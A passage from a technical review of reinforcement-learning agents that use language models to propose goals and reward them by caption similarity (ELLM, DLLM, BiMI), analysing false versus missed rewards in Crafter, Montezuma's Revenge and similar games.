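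The learned captioner made exploration worse. The paper's main text calls ELLM "overall robust" to it, while the graph's caption says that performance dropped, especially for ELLM, but remained relatively good. Both descriptions are based on three training runs. I give more weight to the graph's caption because the simulator was still filtering out the failures, and a fully learned captioner would presumably do worse.

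### Captions in a fixed format

*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DLLM, a related agent that learns a model of the game and practises in imagined sequences of 15 steps. For each imagined step, the model predicts the caption's vector, and the agent earns a reward if that vector's similarity to a goal is above 0.5. DLLM can therefore earn a reward for an event that its model predicts but that has not happened. Unlike ELLM, it also receives the game's own reward.

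The agent receives a reward for each goal only the first time a caption matches it in a sequence. Liu and colleagues found that rewarding repeat matches clearly lowered performance in Crafter. They also scale each reward by how novel the goal is, so the reward gradually shrinks as a goal becomes familiar.

DLLM adds up the rewards for all matching goals, whereas ELLM rewards only the best match. In the earlier example, if both "chop tree" and "chop grass" are on the list, chopping a tree earns 0.85 under ELLM. Under DLLM it earns 0.85 + 0.62 = 1.47, before the adjustment for novelty. A false positive can therefore increase DLLM's reward even when the agent has also reached a real goal.

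Liu and colleagues use a learned captioner throughout, similar in design to the one from Du's group. But they trained it on labels from a modified simulator, all in a few fixed formats, such as "attack the zombie" or "go to the kitchen". They also prompt the language model for goals in much the same form. This removes most of the variety that caused trouble in the human captions.

They publish a reward confusion matrix for HomeGrid, a small simulated house where a robot fetches things and opens bins, and report strong accuracy even on situations unlike those in the training data. This result is hard to compare directly with the Crafter matrix because the game and the caption style both differ. But the higher accuracy is consistent with the fixed wording of HomeGrid's captions, and it does not show that the captioner would work on sentences written by people.

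The researchers also made the events in HomeGrid easier to recognise. The robot can open a bin with a pedal, by lifting the lid or by grasping it, and these actions look the same in the original game. The researchers added an icon for each action, which appears only if the bin opens. The captioner can therefore tell whether these actions succeeded from an icon that the simulator adds to the picture.

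### Likeness, progress and intent

The similarity score measures how alike two captions are, so a score of 0.62 does not mean that the agent is 62% of the way to its goal. If the goal is "place crafting table", the agent first needs wood, so chopping a tree is progress. But the captions have little in common, and the agent probably gets no reward. Placing a plant could easily score higher because it shares a verb with the goal, although it brings the agent no closer to placing the table.

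An exact match earns a reward of 1 whether the goal is "drink water", "make iron pickaxe" or "mine grass", so the reward doesn't measure how valuable the goal is. Anyone who combines it with another reward has to decide how much weight to give a match. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of the caption rewards in Crafter, the results were catastrophic. They concluded that the agent had pursued the suggested goals instead of the game's own reward. Halving the weight made performance only slightly worse.

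Cosine similarity depends heavily on wording, even when it is used to measure meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a program that uses it to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. One original instruction was to withhold a study drug from anyone who reported chest tightness, and the altered version was to administer it. Their similarity was 0.96, above the program's threshold of 0.60. The program approved all 56 altered instructions. Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, so a reversal can stay closer to the original wording than a faithful paraphrase, which may replace almost every word.

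A better encoder would help, but only partly. Frias compared nine encoder configurations on reversals and paraphrases that kept about the same number of the original words. The best two ranked the paraphrases above the reversals 79% to 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the best threshold typically shifted by about 0.26 depending on how many words the two texts shared, which the program does not measure separately. The test was small, with ten pairs for each combination of wording and meaning, and the texts had nothing to do with games. Still, the problem is close to the one in Crafter, where "chop tree" and "chop grass" differ by one word and "You gathered some wood" shares none with either.

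The NetHack experiments include a more direct test of whether the reward follows a user's intent. Zheng and colleagues gave their simplified ELLM two opposite goals, one to collect gold but not kill monsters and the other to kill monsters but not collect gold. The two agents behaved almost identically, collecting similar amounts of gold and killing similar numbers of monsters.

This version of ELLM represents a text by adding up the vectors of its words, so word order makes no difference. The two goals as summarised here use almost the same words, but "not" applies to a different part of each. The researchers' full prompts were longer and less symmetrical, but both still mentioned gold and monsters. SentenceBERT takes word order into account and should do better, but when Zheng's group tried it, training was about 20 times slower.

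They also had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, label the game's messages as helpful or unhelpful for each goal, much like the judge in the Ultimatum Game. Agents trained on these labels did behave differently, with one concentrating on gold and the other on combat. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because its prompt included example messages with the correct labels for the goal. In one example, picking up five gold pieces was labelled as not aligned with the combat goal. The simplified ELLM received only the description of the goal.

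A program can also check the event instead of its description. In *SCALAR* (2026), a language model writes reward code for Craftax Classic, a fast version of Crafter, and the code checks changes in the agent's inventory. Hitting a stone without a pickaxe earns no reward for collecting stone, because no stone appears in the inventory. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the sentence encoder, but uses it to turn the goal into an input for the agent. The reward is 1 on the step where the goal succeeds and 0 on every other step. Both approaches avoid rewarding a caption just for resembling the goal, but they need a success test for every goal, which comparing captions was meant to make unnecessary.

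## Letting the language model propose the goals

In ELLM, a language model writes the list of goals. Comparing captions can show whether the agent has reached a goal, but not whether the goal was worth reaching. Even with a perfect captioner, the agent would be rewarded for mining grass if "mine grass" were on the list.

### Sensible goals instead of new ones

An agent without a task can explore by looking for anything new. But novelty is easy to find and often useless. Leaves moving on a tree never look the same twice, and an agent in a house could spend forever on new arrangements of the furniture. People explore differently. In an unfamiliar video game, they try keys on doors, climb ladders and suspect that a snake is an enemy. Du and colleagues want to give an agent this kind of knowledge, so they set three requirements for its goals:

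- The goals should be diverse, so that some are likely to resemble whatever task comes later.
- They should be sensible, such as chopping a tree rather than drinking it, or drinking water rather than walking into lava.
- They should fit the situation. Chopping a tree is a good goal only if there is a tree in view.

The language model is queried in one of two ways. In the open-ended form, the prompt contains a description of the scene and the question "What do you do?", and each line of the answer becomes a goal. In the yes-or-no form, a program lists every possible goal, queries the model about each one separately, and accepts a goal if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". The open-ended form can produce goals that nobody thought of, including some that the game doesn't allow. The yes-or-no form avoids goals that the game doesn't allow, but somebody has to be able to list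 all the possible goals.

The Crafter experiments use the open-ended form with Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on program code. The prompt doesn't list the game's objects, but it contains two example scenes with suitable goals, mainly to show the format.

### What the model suggested and what earned a reward

Du and colleagues sorted the goals into four kinds. They also tried a second prompt that had only one example scene with two goals, along with nine written rules. One rule told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft.

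| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested | Rewarded | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Attack skeleton | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Senseless | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Wrong for the situation | Make a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in the game | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The agent can't carry out impossible goals or most goals that don't fit the situation, so these never earn a reward. It can carry out senseless goals and be rewarded for them, so with the first prompt they made up twice as large a share of the rewarded goals as of the suggested ones.

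The example scenes also included some of the right answers. With the first prompt, the agent earned rewards for 21 different actions, six of which (28.6%) appeared in the prompt's examples. Only ten of the 21 were good, including those six. Some of the model's apparent common sense may therefore have come from the researchers.

The results with the second prompt largely answer this objection. That prompt revealed only two goals, and the agent explored about as well as before, although the nine rules also helped considerably.

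More surprisingly, exploration held up when the share of good suggestions fell from 65% to 34%. The once-per-episode filter probably explains part of this. A senseless goal is rewarded only once per episode, so it wastes a little time but doesn't reduce the reward for chopping a tree.

### Six achievements per episode

Du and colleagues' verb-noun pairs increased the number of possible actions from 17 to 260, though they also made crafting and fighting easier. The larger number favours ELLM, because an agent choosing among 260 actions, most of them pointless, has more to gain from a language model's suggestions. The game's designer had already built much of the common sense into the original "do" action.

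| Agent | What earns a reward | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Valid goals that fit the situation | About 9 |
| ELLM | The language model's suggestions | About 6 |
| Novelty | Any action tried on the right object, sensible or not | Under 3 |
| APT and RND | Unfamiliar situations, without any goals | Under 3 |

The figures are averages over five training runs. Comparing the first three agents is most informative because they all earn each reward once per episode and differ mainly in which goals count. Removing the senseless goals from the Novelty agent's list would make it close to the oracle. The language model removed enough of them to close at least half the gap between the two.

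APT and RND are no longer the best methods of their kind. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an exploration reward that needs neither a language model nor a task. The paper reports that this method unlocked more achievements than RND and two other methods in Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter. Craftax-Classic has the original 17 actions, so this result doesn't show how the method would compare with ELLM with 260 actions.

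### Seven tasks and a failed handover

Du and colleagues then tested whether this exploration helped agents learn seven tasks, each with its own reward. The tasks were to place a table, attack a cow, make a wooden sword, mine stone, chop four trees in a row, collect water and then chop grass, and put two plants in a row.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the same agent on the new reward. In Crafter this worked badly for every method, including the oracle. Agents often unlearned all their useful behaviour early on, and some stopped moving around to interact with objects. The researchers suspect that the change in how often rewards arrived caused this. For example, an agent that has learned to expect a reward of 1 for chopping a tree gets nothing for it in the sword task, so it lowers its estimate and chops less, although it needs the wood for the sword. Slower learning and rescaled rewards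 solved only part of the problem.

Training a new agent from scratch with the old one as a guide worked better. The new agent sometimes makes random moves to explore, and the researchers replaced half of these with moves chosen by the old agent. With this method, only ELLM had any success on all seven tasks. The version that receives goals as an input did best on average, but the researchers also gave it the sequence of subgoals for each task. The version without this input still had some success on every task.

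Results varied widely between tasks and training runs. ELLM agents had usually learned to place tables and attack cows beforehand, and they learned those tasks reliably. Most had not learned to make a wooden sword, so their success at that task depended on how soon they made one by chance.

### The missing pickaxe

The language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. That is one of Crafter's 22 achievements, and ten others depend on it, including collecting a diamond. An agent may still make a pickaxe by accident, but that earns no reward. It can also earn the reward for "mine stone" without a pickaxe, so even that goal doesn't teach it that it needs one.

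The goal-quality percentages can't reveal this kind of gap because they cover only the goals the model suggested. A model that suggested "chop tree" beside every tree and never suggested anything else would score 100%. To find missing goals, researchers have to start from a list of the correct ones.

A small audit in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) compared subgoals proposed by Qwen-2.5, with 14 billion parameters, against a list of correct ones. On average, the model covered just over half of the correct subgoals. Its plans averaged eight subgoals, although about 3.6 were enough, and roughly five in each plan matched nothing on the correct list. Some of the mismatch arose because the model wrote more detailed steps, such as "Turn left to face the wall" where the correct list had "go to the key". The audit also matched subgoals by shared words, so it would have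 missed some paraphrases.

As remedies, Du and colleagues suggest adding a reward for novelty, telling the language model what the agent has already achieved, putting facts about the game in the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on the game.

### Where does the vase belong?

In Housekeep, the simulated robot works in a single room with five misplaced objects. It can move forward, turn, look up or down, and pick up or put down an object. Because there are few combinations of objects and places, a program asks GPT-3 for a yes or no on whether each object belongs in each place. The robot earns rewards for picking up an object from a place that isn't approved and for putting it in one that is.

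| Share that GPT-3 judged correctly | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right placements | 85.7% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Wrong placements | 93.8% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

GPT-3 was better at rejecting wrong placements than at recognising right ones. But wrong placements are far more common, so even a low error rate on them produces many bad goals. If a task had 8 right placements and 80 wrong ones, a model that accepted 87.5% of the right ones and rejected 90% of the wrong ones would suggest 7 good goals and 8 bad ones.

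The correct answers come from a survey of people, who don't always agree about where things go. GPT-3 suggested putting the vase on the living-room table and did not suggest putting the pan in the living-room cabinet. Both choices differ from the survey's answers, but Du and colleagues consider them reasonable. GPT-3 identified only half of the correct placements in Task 3, which included a golf ball, a helmet and an electric heater. An agent could put these objects in sensible places and still get a low score.

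ELLM put more objects in the right place than the novelty-seeking methods in three of the four tasks. It did especially well in the first two, where GPT-3 was most reliable at identifying the right placements. Fine-tuning also worked here, unlike in Crafter. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the two stages, since the robot tidied first according to the language model's suggestions and then according to people's preferences. However, the version that receives goals as an input got worse when fine-tuning began. Its goals are combined into a single text, so changing one goal changes the whole input.

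### Suggestions alongside the game's reward

DLLM, the agent that trains on imagined sequences, still uses caption similarity as a reward but adds it to Crafter's own reward. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generates five goals every ten steps. Liu and colleagues evaluated DLLM with Hafner's overall score, on which human experts reach 50.5.

After one million steps, DLLM with GPT-4 scored 26.4, while DreamerV3, a similar agent without language, scored 14.5. Dynalang, which received the suggested goals as text but earned no reward for reaching them, scored 16.4. The difference between Dynalang and DLLM suggests that rewarding an agent for reaching the goals matters, although the two also differ in other ways. After five million steps, DLLM scored 38.1.

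GPT-4 proposed goals unsuited to the agent's situation more often than GPT-3.5 did (39% compared with 21%). But 38% of GPT-4's goals were both achievable and new to the agent in that episode, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Agents with GPT-4 scored 2.0 points higher after one million steps and 0.5 points higher after five million, though the second difference is smaller than the variation between runs. ELLM's second prompt likewise produced more unsuitable goals without making exploration worse.

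Results from HomeGrid, the small simulated house, support the same conclusion. When the language model had full information about the house, 67% of its goals were correct, yet the agent did about as well as one that always received correct instructions.

Liu and colleagues also had the language model suggest goals without any information about the agent's situation. The score dropped significantly but stayed above Dynalang's, so part of the benefit comes from knowing what people generally do in such a game. The prompt may also have helped, since its example answer listed five useful goals, including collecting wood and placing a table.

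In another test, the rewards no longer shrank as goals became familiar. The agent did slightly better early in training and much worse later, when it needed to move on from easy goals.

### Goals without a similarity reward

Most later Crafter systems still use goals proposed by a language model but don't reward similarity. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng et al., 2025) first has a language model read Crafter's paper and part of its code, then build a graph of which subgoals depend on which others. During training, one language model proposes several plans, a second criticises them and a third revises them to produce a final plan with three subgoals. A program checks changes in the agent's surroundings and inventory, and gives a bonus reward the first time the agent achieves each subgoal in the plan.

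SGA-ACR scored 17.6 after one million steps, and 16.1 without the bonus for following the plan. Giving the bonus for every repetition was worse than giving none, with a score of 15.5. Removing the information about the game lowered the score to 13.1, a larger drop than removing the bonus caused. The system is a practical answer to the missing pickaxe, but it requires a detailed description of the game in advance, as the researchers acknowledge.

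*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents SGRL, in which a language model writes a program that turns a description of the scene into a few goals, each with a priority. The agent receives these goals as an input and learns from the game's reward, with no extra reward for reaching them. A second model lists the actions that suit each goal, and the system blocks many of the others. This restriction is strictest 40% of the way through training and disappears by 80%.

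| Agent | Game | Training steps | Score | Score without a language model | Reward for reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLLM, GPT-4 | Crafter | 1 million | 26.4 | 14.5 (DreamerV3) | Caption similarity |
| SGA-ACR | Crafter | 1 million | 17.6 | 11.3 (PPO) | Bonus after a check by a program |
| SGRL | Craftax-Classic | 5 million | 33.8 | 24.8 (PPO) | None |

The fairest comparison is within each row, because the same baseline can score very differently in different papers. After one million steps in Crafter, PPO scores 4.6 in Liu and colleagues' results and 11.3 in Fan and colleagues'. At five million steps, SGA-ACR reached 29.6 and DLLM reached 38.1. This gap doesn't show that caption similarity is the better reward, because DLLM trains on imagined sequences and uses GPT-4, while SGA-ACR uses PPO and an 8-billion-parameter language model.

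In SGRL's tests, a version of ELLM with a newer language model scored 28.4, and AdaRefiner, which adjusts its prompts using feedback from the agent, scored 28.5. SGRL scored 43.9 after ten million steps. Deciding which goals come first mattered more than forcing the agent to follow them. Removing the priorities lowered SGRL's score by 8.6 points, while removing the restriction on actions lowered it by 3.9. Keeping the restriction equally strict throughout lowered it by 5.4.

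Members of the same group later fine-tuned a model on the game itself. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses two million pairs of plans for Craftax-Classic as training data. Each pair contains the plan an agent actually had at that moment and a less suitable one, for example from an earlier or later moment. With two standard training methods, the model learned to tell the plans apart almost perfectly, but the agents it guided improved only a little. A third method, which gives more weight to difficult pairs, produced an agent that ranked first on 15 of the 22 achievements and second on the rest. The good plans came from programs written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the smaller model was largely learning from the planning of larger ones.

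Other systems use the language model in different ways. In Crafter, *DSADF* (2025) uses GPT-4o to generate subtasks and gives the agent progressive rewards for them. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* chooses among 256 goals, distinguishing whether the agent can reach a goal now from whether reaching it will help with later goals.

In *SCALAR*, the language model specifies what each skill requires and what it produces, and a planner puts the skills in order. The model can correct a wrong requirement using the agent's first successful attempts. The agent collected a diamond in 88.2% of attempts in Craftax-Classic, 1.9 times the rate of the best competing method. However, this correction needs at least one success, so it can't help with a skill that the agent never performs successfully.

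Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, tested the quality of the plans more directly by giving the same trained agent plans from either a language model or a hand-written planner. The agent had learned by imitation and started each attempt with an empty inventory.

| Success rate | No intermediate goals | Language model's plans | Handwritten planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 22% | 44% |
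| Iron sword | 0% | 41% | 46% |
| Diamond | 1% | 7% | 7% |

Intermediate goals clearly helped, but the language model sometimes planned as if the game were Minecraft. Its plans misused Crafter's tables and furnaces, which stay where the player puts them.

Using a language model to propose goals also slows training. SGRL ran at about 1,850 steps per second, the new version of ELLM at 90 and plain PPO at 13,530. PPO could complete more than 36 million steps in the time SGRL takes to complete five million, so comparing them at equal steps favors the slower methods. Park and colleagues trained a PPO agent with memory for ten billion steps in Craftax-Classic, which took about ten hours on one graphics card. The agent used hand-designed rewards and read the game's state directly rather than images. It scored 97.3, nearly twice as much as human experts, without a language model proposing goals.

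## Why false rewards can do more harm than missed ones

ELLM's learned captioner produced both false rewards and missed ones. Huang and colleagues argue that the false ones do more damage because they draw the agent back to something useless, whereas an agent that misses a reward only keeps searching.

The agents follow a written walkthrough, one instruction at a time. A vision-language model, which can compare pictures with text, rewards an agent when the agent's recent images resemble the current instruction. The game itself gives a reward only for reaching the final goal.

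### From a false reward to a worse policy

The argument has four steps:

1. Rewards along the way shorten the search. When the only reward is at the end, early training resembles a random walk through possible policies, and a random walk needs about D² steps to cover a distance D. Covering a distance of 10 takes about 100 steps, but five separate walks of length 2 take only about 20. This assumes that the instructions divide the route into pieces without adding a long detour.
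2. A reward for following instructions acts as an estimate of what the agent's current state is worth. The true value of a state is the discounted reward that the best policy would still collect from there. This step assumes that definite states, such as holding the key, mark the completion of each instruction.
3. A false reward makes the estimate too high. If reaching the goal earns 1 and γ is 0.9, a state ten steps away is worth 0.39. If the model wrongly credits the agent with an instruction that would have brought it within four steps, the estimate is 0.73.
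4. Estimates that are too high do more harm than estimates that are too low, because the agent seeks out states with high estimates.

The fourth step uses a theorem from *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021). Their method makes the agent plan less far ahead and adds an estimate h(s) of each state's value to its reward as compensation. The theorem splits the agent's shortfall from the best policy into *regret*, which is how badly it solves this easier problem, and *bias*, which is how much the easier problem differs from the real one. The bias is at most a constant times the sum of two discounted totals:

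- how far h falls short of the true values along the best policy's path
- how far h exceeds the values in the easier problem along the agent's own path

The second total is never above zero if h is "pessimistic". But if h is too high in some states, the agent may keep returning to them, and each visit adds to the second total.

This explains how false rewards could do more harm than missed ones, but it doesn't prove that they do. The theorem only sets an upper limit on the bias, and a higher limit need not mean a worse agent. Missed rewards also have a downside, since they increase the first total.

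A missed reward can also break the condition for pessimism, which requires that h(s) never exceed the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate for the best next state. Suppose γ is 0.9, the immediate reward is 0, and a state has a correct estimate of 0.81. If the model misses something and gives the next state 0 instead of 0.9, the limit falls to 0, and 0.81 exceeds it. The h that Huang and colleagues construct is zero except in states that complete an instruction, so it usually fails the condition even if the model makes no mistakes.

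### When a missed reward blocks the rest

A missed reward can leave the agent searching and, worse, block later rewards. In Huang and colleagues' proposed remedy, a pointer marks the current instruction and advances only when the model detects that the agent has completed it. If the agent grabs a key and the model misses it, the pointer stays on the key. The agent then earns nothing for opening the door or for completing any later instruction in that episode. If the model detects each of ten completed instructions 90% of the time, and the agent gets one chance at each, the agent will earn all ten rewards in only 35% of the episodes in which it completes every instruction.

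Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) made an earlier version of this argument in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*. They wrote that an agent can tolerate missed rewards provided it still gets a reward for some other view of the goal. A robot arm that earns nothing when a shadow hides the target can learn from the times when there is no shadow, but an agent whose key is never detected has no reward to learn from.

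Crafter's wooden pickaxe, which ELLM's language model never suggested, is a similar weak point.

### Red pills and unfinished repairs

Huang and colleagues trace many false rewards to two faults of cosine similarity. The first, *state entanglement*, is that it depends more on shared words and images than on what has changed in the world. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word but lead to very different states. "Do not take the red pill" also shares most of its words with "take the red pill" but means the opposite.

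The second, *composition insensitivity*, concerns tasks with several parts. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn the reward after only picking up the tool. One told to turn off a machine and then do maintenance on it may earn the reward for doing the maintenance first, and a real worker who did this could lose a hand.

To test for these faults, the researchers altered matching pairs of image sequences and instructions so that they no longer matched. They reversed the order of the images, negated the instruction, or joined two tasks and then swapped or removed a part in either the images or the instruction, but not both. The model still gave these pairs high scores, even though its training had included similar mismatched pairs as examples to reject.

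The high similarity is partly due to the encoder. Cosine similarity would have been low if the encoder had given the two pills very different vectors. When an encoder loses the order of events, no other way of comparing its vectors can recover that order.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem. On held-out Crafter examples, about 98% of the matches the model accepted were correct, yet agents trained on its rewards did badly. The held-out examples came from expert play, but a beginner spends most of its time in situations an expert never reaches.

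### Three games and a stronger rival

The researchers tested two such reward models. Pixl2R takes only the latest image as input, while ELLM−, named after Du and colleagues' method, takes a sequence of images. They compared both with DEIR, which rewards an agent for seeing something new and does not use the instructions. All the agents learned with PPO.

The researchers tested agents in Crafter, in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which has ladders, keys and locked doors, and in a Minigrid task where the agent must touch at least three objects in the right order. The scores combine the success rates on individual instructions or achievements, as Hafner's Crafter score does.

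| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM− and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

ELLM− is not a replication of ELLM, so its poor result in the Crafter column may not apply to ELLM. ELLM compares fresh suggestions with captions, while ELLM− compares a fixed list of instructions for reaching a diamond with images. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the list itself hindered the agent because it has no instructions for handling zombie attacks. They did not test an agent in Crafter with the same list and perfect rewards, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 16.8 to 10.8 came from false rewards and how much from bad instructions.

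Their objection to ELLM's use of information from inside the simulator is still fair, because ELLM's best results don't show that it would work from pictures alone.

Minigrid offers better evidence of harm. Adding ELLM− to DEIR cut the score from 55.5 to 30.9. Huang and colleagues found many missed rewards there as well as false ones, but a model that missed everything would have given no rewards and left DEIR's score unchanged. Some of the rewards the model gave must therefore have misled the agent.

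### Rewards with errors added on purpose

To study each kind of error separately, the researchers wrote a program that rewards the agent according to its position in Montezuma's Revenge. In one experiment, they removed the rewards from a percentage of the subgoal states. In another, they kept all the correct rewards and added false ones of 0.1, each paid once, over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did.

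Equal percentages of missed and false rewards can produce different amounts of error. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and 20 subgoals worth 1 each. An agent that misses 10% of its rewards loses two, worth 2 in total, while an agent with a 10% rate of false rewards can collect 100 of them, worth 10 in total. Lin, Baweja and Held's robot-arm experiment has the same problem. Learning survived a very high rate of missed rewards but deteriorated sharply as the rate of false ones rose. An untrained robot fails at almost every step, so equal rates produce far more false rewards than missed ones.

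A second set of runs in Montezuma's Revenge is more convincing. The agent had to leave through a particular door. Some agents also received a novelty reward from RND, one of the exploration methods that Du and colleagues compared with ELLM. The middle column measures how much reward the agent earned during training and how quickly.

| Rewards during training | Area under the learning curve | Reached the door |
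|---|---|---|
| Game only | – | 0% |
| Perfect instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and instruction rewards, with small payments for coming close | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and instruction rewards, payable in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues use a novelty reward alone to represent an instruction model that misses everything. Losing every instruction reward lowered the result from 0.608 to 0.550, which is within the variation between runs, while rewarding near misses lowered it to 0.183. Some of those rewards went to agents that had fallen off a cliff close to a target. When rewards didn't depend on the order of steps, agents kept walking to the locked door without the key.

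However, the first two rows show that missed rewards can also do harm. Without a novelty reward, agents with perfect instruction rewards always reached the door and agents with no instruction rewards never did. In this experiment, then, false rewards do more harm than missed ones only when agents have another reason to explore. Huang and colleagues also caution that their tasks have extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm of false ones, and that rewarding partial success can sometimes help an agent explore.

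Perfect instructions also had a drawback. Agents that explored for novelty found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, while those following the walkthrough went down a ladder and across a conveyor belt.

### BiMI: pay once, and pay less for a signal that is always on

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), replaces the graded similarity with

reward = max(match − p, 0).

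Here, match is 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the fraction of steps in the previous training round at which the model reported a match for that instruction. The agent receives this reward once, then the pointer moves to the next instruction.

Suppose the model reports "climb the ladder" at 300 of 1,000 steps. An agent can't finish a climb that often, so most of these reports must be wrong. With p at 0.3, the next match earns a reward of 0.7, compared with 0.99 for an instruction that the model reports at only 10 of 1,000 steps. The discount is rather mild, since a signal that is nearly always wrong still earns 70% of the full reward.

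The researchers set the threshold using examples of instructions that an expert had completed, so that at least 90% of these examples should pass. (Their pseudocode sets it at the 90th percentile of the examples' scores, which would reject about 90% of them, but the reported pass rates of 95% to 98% suggest that this is an error in the pseudocode.) This limits missed rewards but not false ones. In Minigrid, 27% to 30% of the matches that the model accepted on held-out examples were wrong.

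*VLAW* (2026) uses a simpler threshold to judge videos of robots. When its vision-language model answered yes or no directly, it too often judged failed attempts successful, so the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced the number of false successes on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand.

BiMI helped most in Minigrid, where it raised ELLM−'s score from 19.4 to 33.6 and Pixl2R's from 12.4 to 37.5. With DEIR added, the better of the two reached 57.7, only slightly above the 55.5 that DEIR scored alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI alone helped little, but ELLM− with both BiMI and DEIR scored 0.279, well above DEIR's 0.174.

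In Crafter, the threshold and one-time reward raised ELLM−'s score slightly, from 10.8 to 11.1, but adding the discount lowered it to 9.4. Huang and colleagues explain that a Crafter agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the discount reduces rewards for such frequent events because they may be false. The best combination, ELLM− with BiMI and DEIR, scored 13.1, still below the 16.8 of plain PPO, which had no instructions.

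### Bonuses that cancel out

BiMI tries to make false rewards rarer. *Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, makes them cancel out instead. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, on top of the real reward. Take the corridor with the tree at its right end, where a bonus for every step to the right taught the player to step back and forth. Give the third square a potential of 1 and the fourth a potential of 1.5, with γ at 0.9. A step right earns 0.9 × 1.5 − 1, or 0.35. The step back earns 0.9 × 1 − 1.5, or −0.6, which is worth −0.54 after a step's delay. The round trip therefore loses 0.19.

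Over a whole episode, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. If the potential is 0 at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. So even absurd potentials can't change which policy is best. If the designer overrates a dead end, the agent gains reward by entering it and loses that reward when it leaves.

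This guarantee concerns the best policy and doesn't cover how long the agent takes to find it. Cheng and colleagues point out that shaping may not speed up learning, because an ordinary algorithm will still explore to work out the long-term consequences of its actions. They therefore shorten the agent's planning horizon at first and lengthen it as training proceeds, so the guarantee is lost in the early stages.

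Shaping also works only when added to the environment's own reward. ELLM's agent trains without that reward, and if it received only shaping rewards, every policy would earn the same total.

### Asking which state is better

Cheng and colleagues' method works best when the estimates put the states in the right order, even if the numbers are wrong. In their example, a row of ten squares, the values achieved by a player who moves at random are a better guide than those of a short-sighted player who earns more, because the random player's values rise and fall in the right places.

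A language model can order states directly. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, Lin (2025) asks a model which of two consecutive states is closer to the goal. A small network then learns from these answers to score each state, using the same preference formula as a chatbot's reward model. The agent's reward is the change in score from one step to the next.

Lin can ask about the same pair several times. If the model prefers the second state in a fraction c of its answers, the best-fitting difference between the two scores, for that pair alone, is ln(c/(1 − c)). This is 1.39 when c is 80%, 0.41 when c is 60% and 0 when c is 50%. When the model's answers conflict, the reward shrinks towards zero, so a possible false reward becomes a missed one.

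In grid worlds with keys and locked doors, GPT-4 ranked at least 98% of pairs correctly, while the small Llama-3 8B ranked 54% to 69% correctly. Agents trained on one answer per pair from the weakest models failed whenever there was a locked door. Lin then simulated a ranker that was right only 60% of the time, and agents trained on ten of its answers per pair came close to the best possible result.

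The simulated errors were independent, which is the easiest case. Ten such answers have a correct majority 63% of the time, a wrong majority 17% of the time and a tie otherwise. But a real model that misunderstands the task may give the same wrong answer ten times, making the reward false despite unanimous agreement. Something similar happened with a simulated hopping robot when Lin's prompt asked the models to compare its speed. The weaker models favoured moving faster over moving forward without falling. For this robot, using the scores directly as rewards worked better than using their differences.

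Lin's reward also leaves out the γ in the shaping formula. With γ at 0.9, an agent that gains 1 by stepping forward and then loses 1 by stepping back gets a net discounted reward of 0.1. This may be one reason Lin still needed to penalize the agent for each step to prevent reward hacking.

In the same thesis, Lin applies the method to teams. In one game, two agents must press two switches to open a door. Both receive the shared reward whichever one presses, so an idle agent is rewarded for its partner's work. Lin had the language model rank each agent's own moves, on the assumption that the partner would play well. The agents learned the task faster with GPT-4o's rankings than with the shared reward.

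### Does the asymmetry hold up?

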